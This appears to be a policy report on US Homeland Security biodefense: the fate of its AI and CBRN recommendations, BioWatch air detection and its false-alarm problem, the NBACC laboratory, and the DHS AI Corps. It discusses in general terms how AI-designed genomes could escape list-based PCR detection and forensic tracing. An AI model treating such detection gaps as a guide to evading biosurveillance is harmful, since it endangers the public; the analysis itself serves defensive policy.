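King and colleagues did not test whether their method works for larger genomes or whether less skilled users could repeat it. But in a commentary published alongside the paper, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University argued that AI could now compose viral genomes and that "the governance to safely steer it" does not exist, as reported in CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards*.

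CWMD's forecast of lower barriers therefore looks better supported for design by experts than for novices using chat models. For novices, the trial is consistent with Callahan's "not yet", at least up to the summer of 2025.

### What became of the recommendations

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). CWMD's recommendations had no legal force, but they now needed a new sponsor. The White House took up some of the same ideas in *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. The plan called for CAISI to lead government evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, and for a rule requiring institutions that receive federal research funding to use DNA-synthesis providers and equipment that screen sequences and verify customers.

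CWMD wanted the government to write sets of test questions for chat models, with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses". It was unclear what this would involve, according to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*. A precise list of dangerous questions is itself sensitive. To partly address this, CWMD proposed training model evaluators in CBRN threats if they passed background checks or obtained security clearances. It also proposed a common framework for outside testing before a model's release and for reporting hazards afterward.

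This recommendation fared best, although another department took on the work. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not cover every leading company or require public reporting of the tests. In June 2026, Trump signed an order inviting developers to let the government examine certain new models for 30 days before wider release. Models qualify based on their cyber capabilities, so one that could design a biological virus but not attack a computer network could fall outside the arrangement.

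A safe harbor is a promise not to punish people who report a problem in good faith. Callahan told Nover that it could protect a laboratory worker who accidentally created a new threat or noticed something suspicious from civil or criminal prosecution. CWMD could not make that promise on behalf of prosecutors, and Callahan acknowledged that a safe harbor "may need regulation".

Safety researchers who test chat models have a similar problem. The Federation of American Scientists points out that companies forbid them to try to jailbreak a model (get around its safeguards), even to check for national security threats. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Their CBRN programs accept only selected researchers, who must sign confidentiality agreements and cannot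 publish a finding without the company's consent. For security research more generally, the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported in July that five governments had endorsed good practice on disclosure, but that researchers could still be prosecuted under existing computer misuse laws.

CWMD proposed criteria for keeping some chemical and biological data, such as sequences associated with a pathogen's ability to cause disease, out of public databases on which developers could train AI. It also wanted users of high-risk scientific databases to show credentials. Both measures would inconvenience legitimate scientists, and Callahan conceded that large language models had already been trained on much of the public material on biology. The measures would do more to limit future biological models, which need large amounts of sequence data.

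Executive Order 14110 had separately told federal agencies to review whether releasing their own data could help someone make CBRN weapons. If officials had issued the review guidelines on the last permitted day, the reviews would have been due on January 22, 2025, two days after Trump rescinded the order. In August 2026, Inglesby and Hanke were still recommending that developers exclude sensitive viral sequences from training data.

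**Release and theft of models.** A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's permission. CWMD asked for "granular release practices" for weights and source code, presumably meaning options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Defense One reported that CWMD was particularly concerned with biological design tools and other specialized models. CWMD also wanted protection against theft and leaks, including programs to deal with disloyal employees.

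In its study of openly released models, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) also considered the risk that these models would help non-experts obtain CBRN weapons. It suggested that developers might train dangerous knowledge out of a model before release, but admitted that the government had limited understanding of how well such safeguards worked.

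The Trump administration has continued efforts to protect AI from theft. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs the Defense and Energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency to help companies secure advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service does not list the Secretary of Homeland Security among the officials involved. Better security also would not stop a university group from choosing to put its biological model online.

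CWMD recommended more oversight of access to remote-controlled laboratories and "Know Your Customer" checks for high-risk tools and services. It also suggested that biological laboratories consider naming an official to oversee the step from digital designs to physical experiments. The trial by Hong and colleagues strengthens the case for these measures. If beginners mostly fail at the laboratory work, a service that does it for them could matter more than a better chat model.

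Customer checks are most developed in the sale of synthetic DNA. Executive Order 14110 required DHS to develop stress tests for screening systems and report on them every year, but NSTM-6 has since assigned the testing to NIST.

CWMD's remaining proposals were mainly about coordination. It wanted the government to add AI to the plan for carrying out the National Biodefense Strategy, agree on what information about AI and CBRN threats to classify, and brief state and local officials regularly. It named the DHS AI Safety and Security Board, a panel of outside advisers, as one place to exchange information. The board's mandate came from Executive Order 14110, so the order's revocation undercut this proposal too.

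### Convening without the power to compel

CWMD was good at getting people to talk, and rival companies took part. Callahan said some had asked the office to examine their models. Others had hired chemists and biologists, or assigned the problem to their ordinary security teams. Developers could learn from CWMD what worried the government's weapons specialists, which they could not easily learn from a competitor.

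CWMD chose not to turn this access into a testing program. Callahan said the office had recommended against government red-teaming of private models, which means deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses. She preferred to give developers benchmarks for their own tests. She expected the AI Safety Institute, a new Commerce Department body that later became CAISI, to turn the government's knowledge into unclassified guidance.

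Callahan justified the voluntary approach by describing internet advertising in the early 2000s, when she worked as a lawyer with companies that promised to follow broad privacy principles. She said the companies meant well, but each applied the principles in its own way, nobody really enforced them, and the result was a "race to the bottom". She concluded that AI developers needed clearer and more consistent standards. Her example supports enforcement at least as strongly, but CWMD did not propose it.

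This is striking because the President had asked for recommendations on regulating or overseeing models. Callahan told Nover that the office was not seeking new authorities "in the first instance", and cited the view of Alejandro Mayorkas, then Secretary of Homeland Security, that regulation can be backward-looking. She preferred to start with existing laws, such as those on export controls and intellectual property. Other agencies enforce most of those laws, so CWMD would have had to persuade them as well as the companies.

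There were sensible reasons to rely on voluntary guidance. Nobody knew which test results should trigger a legal duty, and a badly chosen threshold would have been hard to change. Congress had also just shown that it could not reliably renew CWMD's existing authority, let alone expand it. But voluntary guidance needed years of steady work, and the office planned to pursue its recommendations through interagency groups and efforts led by the White House. A new president, who took office about seven months after the report became public, could therefore stop the work without a vote in Congress.

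## BioWatch and the DHS record in detecting biological attacks

BioWatch is a network of air collectors that DHS started in 2003 to give early warning if someone releases a biological agent in an American city. It followed the anthrax letters of 2001, which infected 22 people and killed five. DHS has since started three programs to improve or replace it. None has succeeded, so cities still use much the same method as twenty years ago.

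DHS's *CWMD 2025 Statistics* describes BioWatch as the country's only civilian system able to give early warning of a biological attack. BioWatch's record is therefore a good guide to how well DHS might detect a pathogen designed with AI.

### From the air to a decision

A BioWatch collector pulls air through a filter that traps particles. A local worker takes the filter to a laboratory, where staff run a polymerase chain reaction (PCR) test. PCR makes many copies of a chosen stretch of DNA, so staff can detect even a small amount of it. They look for stretches typical of the agents on BioWatch's list. GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) gives the longest time for each step:

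| Step | Longest time |
|---|---|
| Air sampling | 24 hours |
| Collection of the filter and transport | 4 hours |
| Laboratory test | 8 hours |
| Total | 36 hours |

The total can be as short as 12 hours if the agent reaches the filter shortly before collection instead of sitting there for a day.

After a positive result, program staff alert federal, state and local officials, who have to judge whether there has been an attack and whether to take a step as drastic as handing out preventive medicine across a city. Under BioWatch's procedures, nobody takes response measures until the laboratory has verified the agent, so the time officials need to confer and distribute medicine adds to the 36 hours. That may still be fast enough for some diseases. Symptoms of inhaled anthrax usually take days to appear, and treatment works best before they do.

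BioWatch has about 600 collectors, mostly outdoors, in more than 30 metropolitan areas across 22 states. DHS estimates that it protects about a third of the US population. In March 2021, the department's inspector general found that more than half the country had no detection equipment and that BioWatch could not detect several agents already known to be possible threats, according to Axios' *DHS IG finds holes in U.S. bioterrorism detection system* (2021). BioWatch monitors for six agents but treats two of them as one because they are so closely related.

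The full yearly cost is harder to determine. In DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026 BioWatch Grant Program* (2026), FEMA expected to award local agencies $35 million under agreements starting in August 2026. The grants pay for filter collection and, in some cities, laboratory work, but FEMA pays separately for its own staff, support contracts and central supplies. The $83.7 million that Congress moved to FEMA for CWMD's Biological Support Program is probably closer to the annual total, although it may cover other work too.

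### Positive results without an attack

BioWatch laboratories have reported positive results when there had been no attack. According to a 2015 GAO review, the cause was near neighbors, harmless relatives of a listed agent that live naturally in the environment. A test can work as designed and still give a positive result for a near neighbor, because the stretch of DNA it detects is not always unique to the dangerous organism.

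Problems with a detection system are easier to find before it goes into service. DHS built BioWatch in a hurry by adapting air monitors made for other purposes. The National Academies, which advise the federal government on science, concluded in 2011 that DHS had deployed it without enough testing.

GAO found in 2015 that DHS still lacked reliable information on what BioWatch could detect, partly because the department had never set technical performance requirements. Such a requirement might specify the smallest amount of anthrax a collector must catch and how often it must succeed. Without requirements like this, nobody can say how large a release the system would miss.

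GAO recommended that DHS not upgrade BioWatch until it had set requirements, tested the system against them and accounted for the uncertainty in the results. DHS agreed, but GAO still listed the recommendation as open in May 2021, almost six years later.

DHS lists nine measures that FEMA now uses to judge its local partners. All nine cover field work, such as the percentage of time that collectors are working and the percentage of samples that arrive on schedule. The laboratories have their own quality standards, but a city could score perfectly on every field measure and still not know what size of attack its network would detect.

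### Why most alarms would be false

BioWatch would still have a false-alarm problem with a much better test, because attacks are so rare. When almost every sample is harmless, even a tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than true ones, which statisticians call the base-rate problem.

The example below uses the approximate number of BioWatch collectors. The attack rate and error rates are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, and BioWatch's real error rates may be quite different.

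| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per day | 600 | Reported (rounded) |
| Samples in ten years | 2,190,000 | Calculated |
| Attacks in ten years | 1, reaching one filter | Assumed |
| Chance that the test detects an agent on the filter | 99% | Assumed |
| Chance of a false alarm from a harmless filter | 1 in 10,000 | Assumed |
| True alarms expected in ten years | 0.99 | Calculated |
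| False alarms expected in ten years | 219 | Calculated |

The chance that any one alarm is real equals the true alarms divided by all alarms, or 0.99 / (0.99 + 219). That is about 0.45 percent, or 1 in 222, even though the test correctly clears 99.99 percent of harmless samples. The network would produce a false alarm about every 17 days, and after a few dozen of them, officials might well be slow to act on the real one.

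A test that never missed an agent would hardly change this result. Cutting the false alarm rate tenfold would raise the chance that an alarm is real to about 4.3 percent. The rate would have to fall to about 1 in 2.2 million for an alarm to have an even chance of being real.

A second test can help more. If it confirmed 99 percent of true alarms and only 1 percent of false ones, about 2.2 false alarms would remain over the decade, and a confirmed alarm would have about a 31 percent chance of being real. But this works only if the two tests give false alarms for different reasons. A near neighbor that sets off one PCR test will also set off a second test for the same stretch of DNA, so the second test has to examine something else, such as another part of the genome. Officials can also check nearby collectors, since a large release should reach several.

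Faster detection would make false alarms more common. A machine that tested the air every four hours would run six tests a day instead of one and, with the same error rate per test, would produce six times as many false alarms.

### Three attempts at something faster

| Program | Main idea | Hoped-for detection time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 3 (Gen-3) | An automated laboratory in a box | 6 hours or less | DHS cancelled it in April 2014 |
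| Biodetection Technology Enhancement | A sensor that prompts a test on the spot | Faster than BioWatch | DHS cancelled it in September 2018 |
| Biological Detection for the 21st Century (BD21) | Networked sensors and machine learning | 4 to 9 hours | It had not replaced BioWatch by July 2026 |

In 2003, DHS began developing Gen-3, a machine that would collect air, test it every four to six hours and send the results to health officials over a network. This would have saved time and the cost of sending someone to fetch a filter every day. DHS approved the acquisition in October 2009, but GAO found in 2012 that the department had not compared a full set of alternatives or weighed the costs against the benefits. DHS then commissioned an outside analysis, which did not find a large enough benefit to justify the cost of switching. DHS cancelled the program.

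Biodetection Technology Enhancement was a more modest upgrade to the existing system. A sensor would monitor the air continuously, and when it went off, responders would test a sample on site. DHS had accepted GAO's advice to first determine what BioWatch could do, but it went ahead with a demonstration anyway. It abandoned the upgrade because of the cost and because the sensors raised too many false alarms.

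DHS began BD21 in 2019 and placed it in the class of programs expected to cost $1 billion or more over their lifetimes. BD21 kept the same type of sensor and added software. The sensors had trouble telling biological agents from pollen, soil and diesel exhaust, which can give off signals in the same range. DHS hoped that a machine-learning algorithm would learn the normal background of each location and flag only departures from it. Program staff collected outdoor data in 12 jurisdictions in 2019 and indoor data at two New York-area sites starting in November 2020. GAO cautioned that nobody had used such algorithms to detect biological agents in a civilian city.

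The House science committee had already called in 2019 for BD21 to end. According to HSToday, the committee cited tests in which the technology detected material simulating smallpox or other deadly viruses in only 8 of 168 attempts. This was arguably a more serious weakness than the false alarms, because software can learn to ignore a sensor's reaction to pollen but can't recover a signal the sensor never produced.

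The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense had wanted to end BioWatch since 2015. In *Saving Sisyphus* (October 2021), it called the system a failure and thought BD21 was headed for failure too, according to Defense Daily. It argued that taking 36 hours to detect an attack was so slow that health officials would probably recognize the crisis first. That is more plausible for a fast-acting agent or a small release than for a large anthrax release, where a day or two of warning would be valuable.

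### The center that was supposed to connect the data

A new disease may show up in hospital records, veterinary reports or the news before any air filter catches it. The National Biosurveillance Integration Center is meant to combine this information. In 2023, GAO criticized the center for missing performance measures, after raising more basic problems in earlier years.

GAO found that the center had no clear purpose and collaborated too little with other agencies. DHS carried out GAO's early recommendations, but in 2015 GAO found that partner agencies still had only limited participation in the center's work. GAO set out options for Congress and the department, ranging from helping the center do its existing job better to repealing the law that established it.

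Weak participation is especially harmful to an integration center because the center depends on information that others collect. A health agency with its own data and analysts may see little reason to send the data to DHS and get back a summary. DHS will also find it hard to ask for more help if it can't explain what the center adds.

BD21 made the center's role less clear. Its planners wanted a central place to combine information from DHS agencies and outside partners, but GAO noted that they hadn't explained in detail how this would differ from what the center already had, or make use of it. After the break-up of CWMD, the center went to the Secretary's office and BioWatch went to FEMA, which further separated the two kinds of surveillance.

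### Agents that are not on the list

PCR finds only the sequences that laboratory staff chose in advance. That suits BioWatch's original purpose, because natural anthrax released by a terrorist will contain those sequences. An engineered version of a listed agent might still contain them. But a pathogen with a largely new genome could pass through every BioWatch laboratory without a positive result.

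Adding more tests to the list would not solve this because, as GAO pointed out, the features that would identify a modified agent may be known only to the attacker. King and colleagues have shown, with bacteriophages, that a model can now generate a working viral genome.

Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so nobody has to choose a target first. Software then compares the fragments with databases of known organisms. The extra detail should help distinguish a known agent from a close relative. If the agent is unknown, the important fragments may have no good match, and the software has to estimate from the sequence alone whether they could belong to something dangerous.

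This is difficult because unmatched DNA fragments are normal. City air carries DNA from soil bacteria, plants, pets and people, and many microbes are not in any database. A search for anything unusual will also turn up many more harmless results than a search for anthrax, which makes the base-rate problem harder.

Sequencing has other limits as a replacement for PCR. It can miss a purified toxin, which is a protein and may come without any DNA. It also doesn't shorten the time a filter spends in the collector, which can be a day, so a faster warning would still need more frequent sampling or a different kind of sensor.

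### What DHS planned in 2026

FEMA's Office of Resilience now runs BioWatch through its CBRN Operational Support Directorate. FEMA is the fourth part of DHS to run the program, after the Science and Technology Directorate (until 2007), the Office of Health Affairs and CWMD. The new agreements with local agencies can run until July 2031, which suggests FEMA expects to keep the daily filter collection for years.

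The Science and Technology Directorate has started looking for a successor. In May it asked companies and researchers how AI could improve biosurveillance. FedScoop's *DHS seeks information on AI-powered biosurveillance* reports that the directorate was interested in automated monitoring and in software that spots anomalies across data from transport, the border, supply chains and agriculture. The directorate did not plan to answer questions and set a deadline about two weeks after publication, which favored firms with existing products. It has also included early detection of biological threats in its challenges for the Genesis Mission, a federal effort to speed up research with AI, according to HSToday's *DHS S&T Announces New Genesis Mission Challenges to Safeguard America’s Future*.

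On September 8 DHS opened the *Ready, Set...ID the Biothreat Challenge* (2026), a competition for algorithms that can find known, novel and unknown threats in metagenomic data from the environment. Newsroom America's *DHS S&T Names Eight Finalists* (2026) carries the department's November 17 announcement of the first results. The finalists include teams from Rice University, the University of Texas at Austin and UCLA, as well as several companies, and receive up to $10,000 each. Up to three of them will then receive up to $75,000 each and advance to a final stage with a top prize of up to $450,000. DHS described the algorithms it wanted as "artificially intelligent" in September and as "super intelligence" in November, although the task had not changed.

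The competition addresses the right weakness, because it calls for methods that don't depend on a fixed list. Judging the entries will be harder than judging a contest for known agents, because testing whether an algorithm can recognize an unknown threat requires sequences that are new to it, and realistic ones may be too sensitive to hand out. Developers of biological models know what designed sequences look like and could help DHS build safer stand-ins.

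A good algorithm also needs an agency to adopt it. In 2018 the directorate and the integration center ran a similar $300,000 competition for early-warning systems based on existing data, and a team at Boston Children's Hospital won the $150,000 grand prize for a system called Pandemic Pulse (DHS S&T, 2018). Prizes can produce a prototype, but running one every day takes a permanent budget. For BioWatch that budget is at FEMA, whose agreements with local agencies exclude research projects. The agreements also bar anyone who is not a US citizen from serving as principal investigator, which rules out many machine-learning researchers. FEMA does, however, pursue improvements to BioWatch centrally, so a finalist would probably have to persuade the program office.

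Larger sums may follow. In September Julie Brewer, the directorate's deputy under secretary, said it would be "making large investments in this space" and hiring people to lead the work, according to FedScoop's *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (2026). Biosurveillance is now one of the directorate's three main priorities. But Brewer gave no dollar figure, and the directorate had recently lost many of its staff. The plan mainly shows what its leaders want until Congress appropriates money for it.

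### Testing and money

DHS's defenders think critics of BioWatch usually overlook why the department struggled to improve it. Mauroni (2026), a longtime observer of US biodefense, wrote *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?* in response to a *New York Times* article about the country's continuing vulnerability 25 years after the anthrax letters. He recalls that the defense contractor Northrop Grumman offered an improved BioWatch years ago, but it cost more and DHS lacked the capacity to test it properly. He also blames Congress for refusing to fund improvements and deliberately holding the department back. He adds that nobody wanted to be blamed for closing BioWatch if an attack later occurred that it might have detected.

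This is one man's account, and he doesn't name the acts of Congress he has in mind. His point about testing fits GAO's findings, since DHS has never decided what its current detector must do and so can hardly judge whether a new one is better. His point about Congress excuses DHS less, because GAO had advised the department to reconsider Gen-3 and delay later upgrades, which gave lawmakers good reason to hesitate. The two problems probably reinforced each other. DHS couldn't show that a new detector was worth buying, and without that evidence it was hard to ask for more money.

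Mauroni also objects to judging all of US preparedness by its air detectors. He has a point, because BioWatch staff do more than collect filters. The program supported more than 1,300 events, trainings and exercises in 2025, according to DHS. This practice helps a city respond to any outbreak, including one that a doctor notices first. But it can't make up for failing to detect a silent release, and a city could hold the exercises without a network of collectors.

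If a lack of testing is the main reason for the failures, the new test sites may be the most useful part of the 2026 plans. DHS already tests detectors in the New York subway, and FedScoop quotes Brewer as saying that about 16 technologies are usually under evaluation there at once. Austin, Miami and Seattle are possible additions. Testing in different cities matters because the natural background in the air changes with climate, season and traffic, and an algorithm trained to ignore New York's dust may raise constant alarms in Miami. The sites would also let DHS follow GAO's 2015 request to decide what a detector must be able to catch and then measure whether it does.

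## The federal biodefense laboratory at Fort Detrick and the attempt to close it

Scientists at NBACC, the DHS laboratory at Fort Detrick, could help identify the agent and its source if a BioWatch filter detected a real attack. NBACC, which DHS tried to close in 2017, is also one of the few civilian government laboratories that could safely test a dangerous biological claim by experiment.

### Two centers in one building

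DHS's *National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center* traces the laboratory to the anthrax letters and states that the capabilities it now houses did not exist before them. DHS presented the idea for the laboratory in 2003, and President Bush's April 2004 biodefense directive called for a forensic center within it, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

Construction of the laboratory began in June 2006 at an estimated cost of $128 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center*. The building cost $143 million and opened in 2010. It has laboratories at biosafety levels 2, 3 and 4. Level 4, the highest, is for agents such as Ebola virus that can kill people and have often had no vaccine or treatment. The Army and the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases have their own level 4 laboratories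 at Fort Detrick.

NBACC has two centers. Scientists in the National Biological Threat Characterization Center study how dangerous agents behave, such as how long they survive in air. The National Bioforensic Analysis Center examines evidence from suspected biological crimes. An ordinary crime laboratory can't safely open an envelope that may contain anthrax. According to *Just hold your breath*, a 2017 post on the local news blog Progressive Charlestown, the FBI placed a team of its own examiners at the bioforensic center because they could look for fingerprints and human DNA on contaminated items there.

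NBACC mostly leaves developing vaccines and drugs to others, despite the word "countermeasures" in its name. Its staff look for gaps in what is known about an agent and suggest countermeasures to other agencies, a spokesman told Capital News Service (*Maryland lawmakers move to block Fort Detrick biolab shutdown*, 2017).

DHS owns NBACC, but a contractor, the Battelle National Biodefense Institute, runs it as a federally funded research and development center. This arrangement lets the contractor hire scientists outside the civil service and work for the government long term. NBACC had more than 180 staff in 2017 and more than 150 in 2020. Its 2017 budget was about $60 million, or roughly $330,000 per employee, partly because a high-containment building is expensive to run regardless of how much research is done there.

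### How investigators trace a sample

DHS told the Senate Homeland Security Committee in 2011 that its bioforensics program was meant to give investigations of biological attacks "a sound technical and operational basis". The anthrax case was one such investigation, and investigators did most of their work on it before NBACC had its own building.

Scientists first identified the bacteria in the letters as the Ames strain, which narrowed the search but did not identify a single source because many laboratories used that strain for research. When technicians grew the spores, a few colonies looked different from the rest. Sequencing showed that these colonies carried mutations, and the FBI commissioned tests for four of the mutations. Because so few colonies carried them, a stock containing all four was unlikely to match the letters by chance.

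The FBI then collected more than 1,000 samples of the Ames strain from laboratories and ran the four tests on them. Eight tested positive for all four mutations, and investigators linked those eight to one flask at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick. The Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, the scientist in charge of the flask, had sent the letters. He died in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him.

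In 2011 the National Academies reviewed the science and found it consistent with the flask being the source, but not enough to prove this by itself. Many people had access to the flask or to material from it, so even a perfect match would have identified only the stock. To identify the culprit, investigators still needed laboratory records, emails and interviews.

This method requires something to compare the sample with. If an AI model had largely composed a virus's genome, the virus might have no parent stock, and a search of reference collections could find only distant relatives. Investigators would have to rely more on fingerprints, purchase records and the DNA supplier's files. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues treat attribution as a form of deterrence, reasoning that people are less likely to attack if they expect to be caught. Designed genomes could weaken that deterrent unless forensic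 scientists find other ways to trace them.

### How long the COVID-19 virus survives

The other half of NBACC produced its best-known public results in 2020, when nobody knew how long the COVID-19 virus stayed infectious outside the body. In *Airborne SARS-CoV-2 Is Rapidly Inactivated by Simulated Sunlight* (2020), Schuit and colleagues sprayed artificial saliva containing the virus into a rotating drum, which kept the droplets suspended. They shone artificial sunlight through a window in the drum, varied the humidity, and took samples over time to measure how much virus could still infect cells.

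If the virus decays at a constant rate *k*, the fraction still infectious after *t* minutes is e^(−kt), and 90 percent of the virus is inactivated after ln(10)/*k* minutes. In light typical of summer, *k* was 0.306 per minute, which gives about 8 minutes.

| Conditions, virus in artificial saliva | Average decay rate per minute | Time to lose 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Air, no sunlight | 0.008 | 286 minutes |
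| Air, late winter or early fall sunlight | 0.121 | 19 minutes |
| Air, summer sunlight | 0.306 | 8 minutes |

The figure for darkness is much less certain than the others because the variation between tests was larger than the average rate. In the air, humidity alone made no significant difference.

Biryukov and colleagues, in *Increasing Temperature and Relative Humidity Accelerates Inactivation of SARS-CoV-2 on Surfaces* (2020), put droplets of artificial saliva containing the virus on steel, plastic and glove material in the dark. At 24°C, the virus lost half its infectivity in 6.3 to 18.6 hours, depending on the humidity. At 35°C, this took 1.0 to 8.9 hours. The type of surface made little difference.

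These experiments measured how long the virus survived, not how often people caught it. They suggested that a sunny park was safer than a dark room, but most people caught the disease indoors, where ventilation and crowding also mattered. Still, the laboratory produced usable numbers within months of a new virus appearing, because it already had the drum, the containment and people trained to use both.

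NBACC's defensive research has worried arms control experts because the same measurements would interest someone planning an attack. How long an agent survives in sunlight, for example, helps determine how far it could spread after a release.

### The attempt to close it

In late May 2017, President Trump's fiscal 2018 budget request proposed cutting the Science and Technology Directorate by 28 percent and ending NBACC's funding. The same week, DHS wrote to the laboratory, telling it to start closing on October 1 and finish by September 30, 2018. Research was to stop by March 2018, according to RAND's *A Countering Bioterrorism Facility Worth a Second Look* (2017).

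DHS argued that other facilities could replicate the laboratory's capabilities and that the directorate should concentrate on priorities "such as border security and immigration technology". The argument had some merit, since two other level 4 laboratories stood on the same base. But those laboratories had their own missions, and to use a spare containment suite there, the FBI would also need examiners, procedures for handling evidence and room in the schedule.

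The cut was one of several. CyberScoop's *House funding bill for DHS follows Trump plan to cut research* reported that DHS was preparing to shut three of its five national laboratories. Across the government, the budget request would have reduced health security spending by $1.25 billion, or 9 percent, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *President's proposed FY2018 budget includes largest cut to health security programs* (2017).

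Maryland's members of Congress objected, but members usually do when a local employer is about to close, so the objections from outside the state are better evidence that the laboratory mattered. Tom Ridge, a Republican and the first Secretary of Homeland Security, and former senator Joseph Lieberman led the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense (2017), which later became the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. They complained that the administration had given neither a rationale for ending these functions nor a plan for moving them elsewhere. RAND's commentary also criticized the lack of a replacement, at a time when the knowledge needed for biological weapons was spreading.

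The House appropriations bill initially followed the President's request. By September, the House had restored the full $60 million, according to Tradeline's *National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center Awarded Full Funding* (2017).

Supporters also used the annual defense authorization bill, which was more likely to pass than a separate bill about one laboratory. Representative John Delaney added a ban on closing or transferring any level 4 laboratory until someone had analyzed its work in more depth. Senators Ben Cardin and Chris Van Hollen added a transition period, barring federal spending on the "closure, transfer, or other diminishment" of NBACC until one year after the bill became law or 180 days after Congress received the analysis, whichever came later. The word "diminishment" was useful because an agency can severely weaken a laboratory without formally closing it.

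The laboratory survived and was studying a new coronavirus less than three years later. NBACC had advantages that CWMD lacked when its authorization lapsed: a building in a particular congressional district, the FBI as a customer, and senators willing to spend time on it. Its defenders also only had to stop a cut, whereas CWMD needed Congress to pass a new authorization.

DHS leader Julie Brewer later described the laboratories differently, telling ExecutiveGov that they were key because they allow DHS "to do much of the science in-house".

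### Money and status in 2026

NBACC remains part of the Science and Technology Directorate, whose total budget has been fairly steady. The directorate received $742 million for fiscal 2025 under the full-year continuing resolution, and the administration requested $754 million for fiscal 2027. The request provides for closing the animal disease center on Plum Island, New York, rather than NBACC, according to the Congressional Research Service.

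NBACC's share is harder to determine. On May 18, 2026, the Office of Management and Budget (2026) approved $127.85 million for all the directorate's laboratory facilities, in an account that stays open through fiscal 2027. If NBACC still costs about as much as it did in 2017, it would take nearly half of that money, but inflation and changes in its work make this only a rough guess.

NBACC may receive little of the CWMD research money that Congress moved to the directorate in 2026. Only $2 million of it was for technical forensics, and much of CWMD's research had been about nuclear material.

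The directorate's loss of almost a quarter of its federal employees also affects NBACC less directly than it affected CWMD. Battelle employs most of the scientists, so federal hiring freezes and resignation offers don't directly reduce their numbers. But they still need federal managers to approve projects, and the laboratory can be underused if too few managers are available to do so.

### When defense resembles weapons work

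The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans developing, producing or keeping pathogens in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Whether an experiment is legal can therefore depend on its purpose, which is much harder for an outside observer to see than the equipment.

Critics raised this objection to NBACC before it had a building. In *Biodefense Crossing the Line* (2004), Leitenberg, Leonard and Spertzel criticized plans that one of the center's officials had presented that year, which included growing, modifying, stabilizing, packaging and dispersing agents. James Leonard had led the US delegation that negotiated the convention, and Richard Spertzel had run biological weapons inspections in Iraq for the United Nations. The three argued that, taken together, this work could amount to weapons development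 in the guise of threat assessment, and that other countries would certainly see it that way.

Their concern was partly about precedent. If the United States may make a new variant to learn whether an enemy could, so may every other country, and each can cite the others' programs as the threat. The anthrax case adds a practical worry, since the FBI traced the attack to a biodefense laboratory. More laboratories and trained staff mean more people who could misuse what they know.

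Petro and Carus defended the research in *Biological Threat Characterization Research* (2005). Intelligence about other countries' programs is often limited, and without experiments the government has to guess which threats are real. A wrong guess can waste years of spending on vaccines and detectors, or leave a serious danger unaddressed. DHS responds to the legal objection by saying that officials and lawyers review projects for compliance with the convention. The Congressional Research Service describes congressional oversight of such programs as key to keeping biodefense transparent.

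Legal review is a good safeguard against a scientist who drifts into forbidden work, but it does less to reassure a foreign government, which can't attend the review or read classified results. Measuring how sunlight affects a virus that is already infecting millions of people is easy to defend, but making a more dangerous virus to see whether it is possible is much harder, even if the same lawyers approve both.

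### What the laboratory could do about AI

When a biological model proposes a toxin or a viral genome, software can estimate whether it would work, but usually only an experiment can confirm it. Most of King and colleagues' bacteriophage designs failed even after careful filtering. Without experiments, a developer could restrict a useful model because of alarming designs that would not work, or overlook the few that would. NBACC has the containment, security and trained staff to test such designs, unlike people who evaluate AI models with software alone.

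No public evidence shows that NBACC has tested an AI model's output in this way. Some of its work is classified, so it may have done this without announcing it, but AI companies have no known earlier project to use as a template.

Testing the most worrying designs would also mean making them. A positive result would turn a model's prediction into a design known to work, and the testing would be the kind of threat characterization that Leitenberg, Leonard and Spertzel objected to. Scientists can avoid some of these problems by working with substitutes, such as a harmless protein related to a toxin. If a model can redesign the harmless protein and keep it working, it may be able to do the same with the toxin, though the inference is imperfect.

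It would be safer to start with data NBACC already has. Its scientists have unpublished measurements of the properties of known agents, and an evaluator with clearance could ask a model to predict them. Doing well would show that the model had knowledge it could not have copied from the internet, and nobody would have to make anything new. The model's developer would need DHS's agreement, because Battelle runs the laboratory for the department and can't sell its services independently. The developer would also have to accept that it might learn only the model's score, not which answers were right.

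## The DHS AI Corps and the hiring of machine-learning staff

NBACC employs many pathogen specialists, but testing an AI model also requires people who understand machine learning. In 2024 DHS set out to hire dozens of such people for its AI Corps and mostly succeeded, but the group had reportedly broken up within about two years. There is no public evidence that its members worked on biological risk.

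### Fifty jobs at the top of the pay scale

In February 2024 DHS announced a "hiring sprint" to recruit 50 AI experts for a new AI Corps. It modeled the corps on the U.S. Digital Service, a White House team of technologists who help other agencies with their projects. According to FedScoop's *DHS seeks 50 artificial intelligence experts for new AI Corps*, the corps would work on fentanyl, child sexual abuse, immigration services, travel security, critical infrastructure and cybersecurity. Biological threats were not on the list, although CWMD was about two months from finishing its report on AI.

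DHS hired under a direct-hire authority that the Office of Personnel Management had issued after President Biden's AI order. Direct hire lets an agency skip the usual competitive ranking and veterans' preference when there is a severe shortage of candidates or a critical need. In its vacancy notice, *IT Specialist Artificial Intelligence*, the department promised to review applications every seven days and expected to make offers within 60 days. Applicants didn't need a degree, but they had to be US citizens and pass a drug test and a background investigation.

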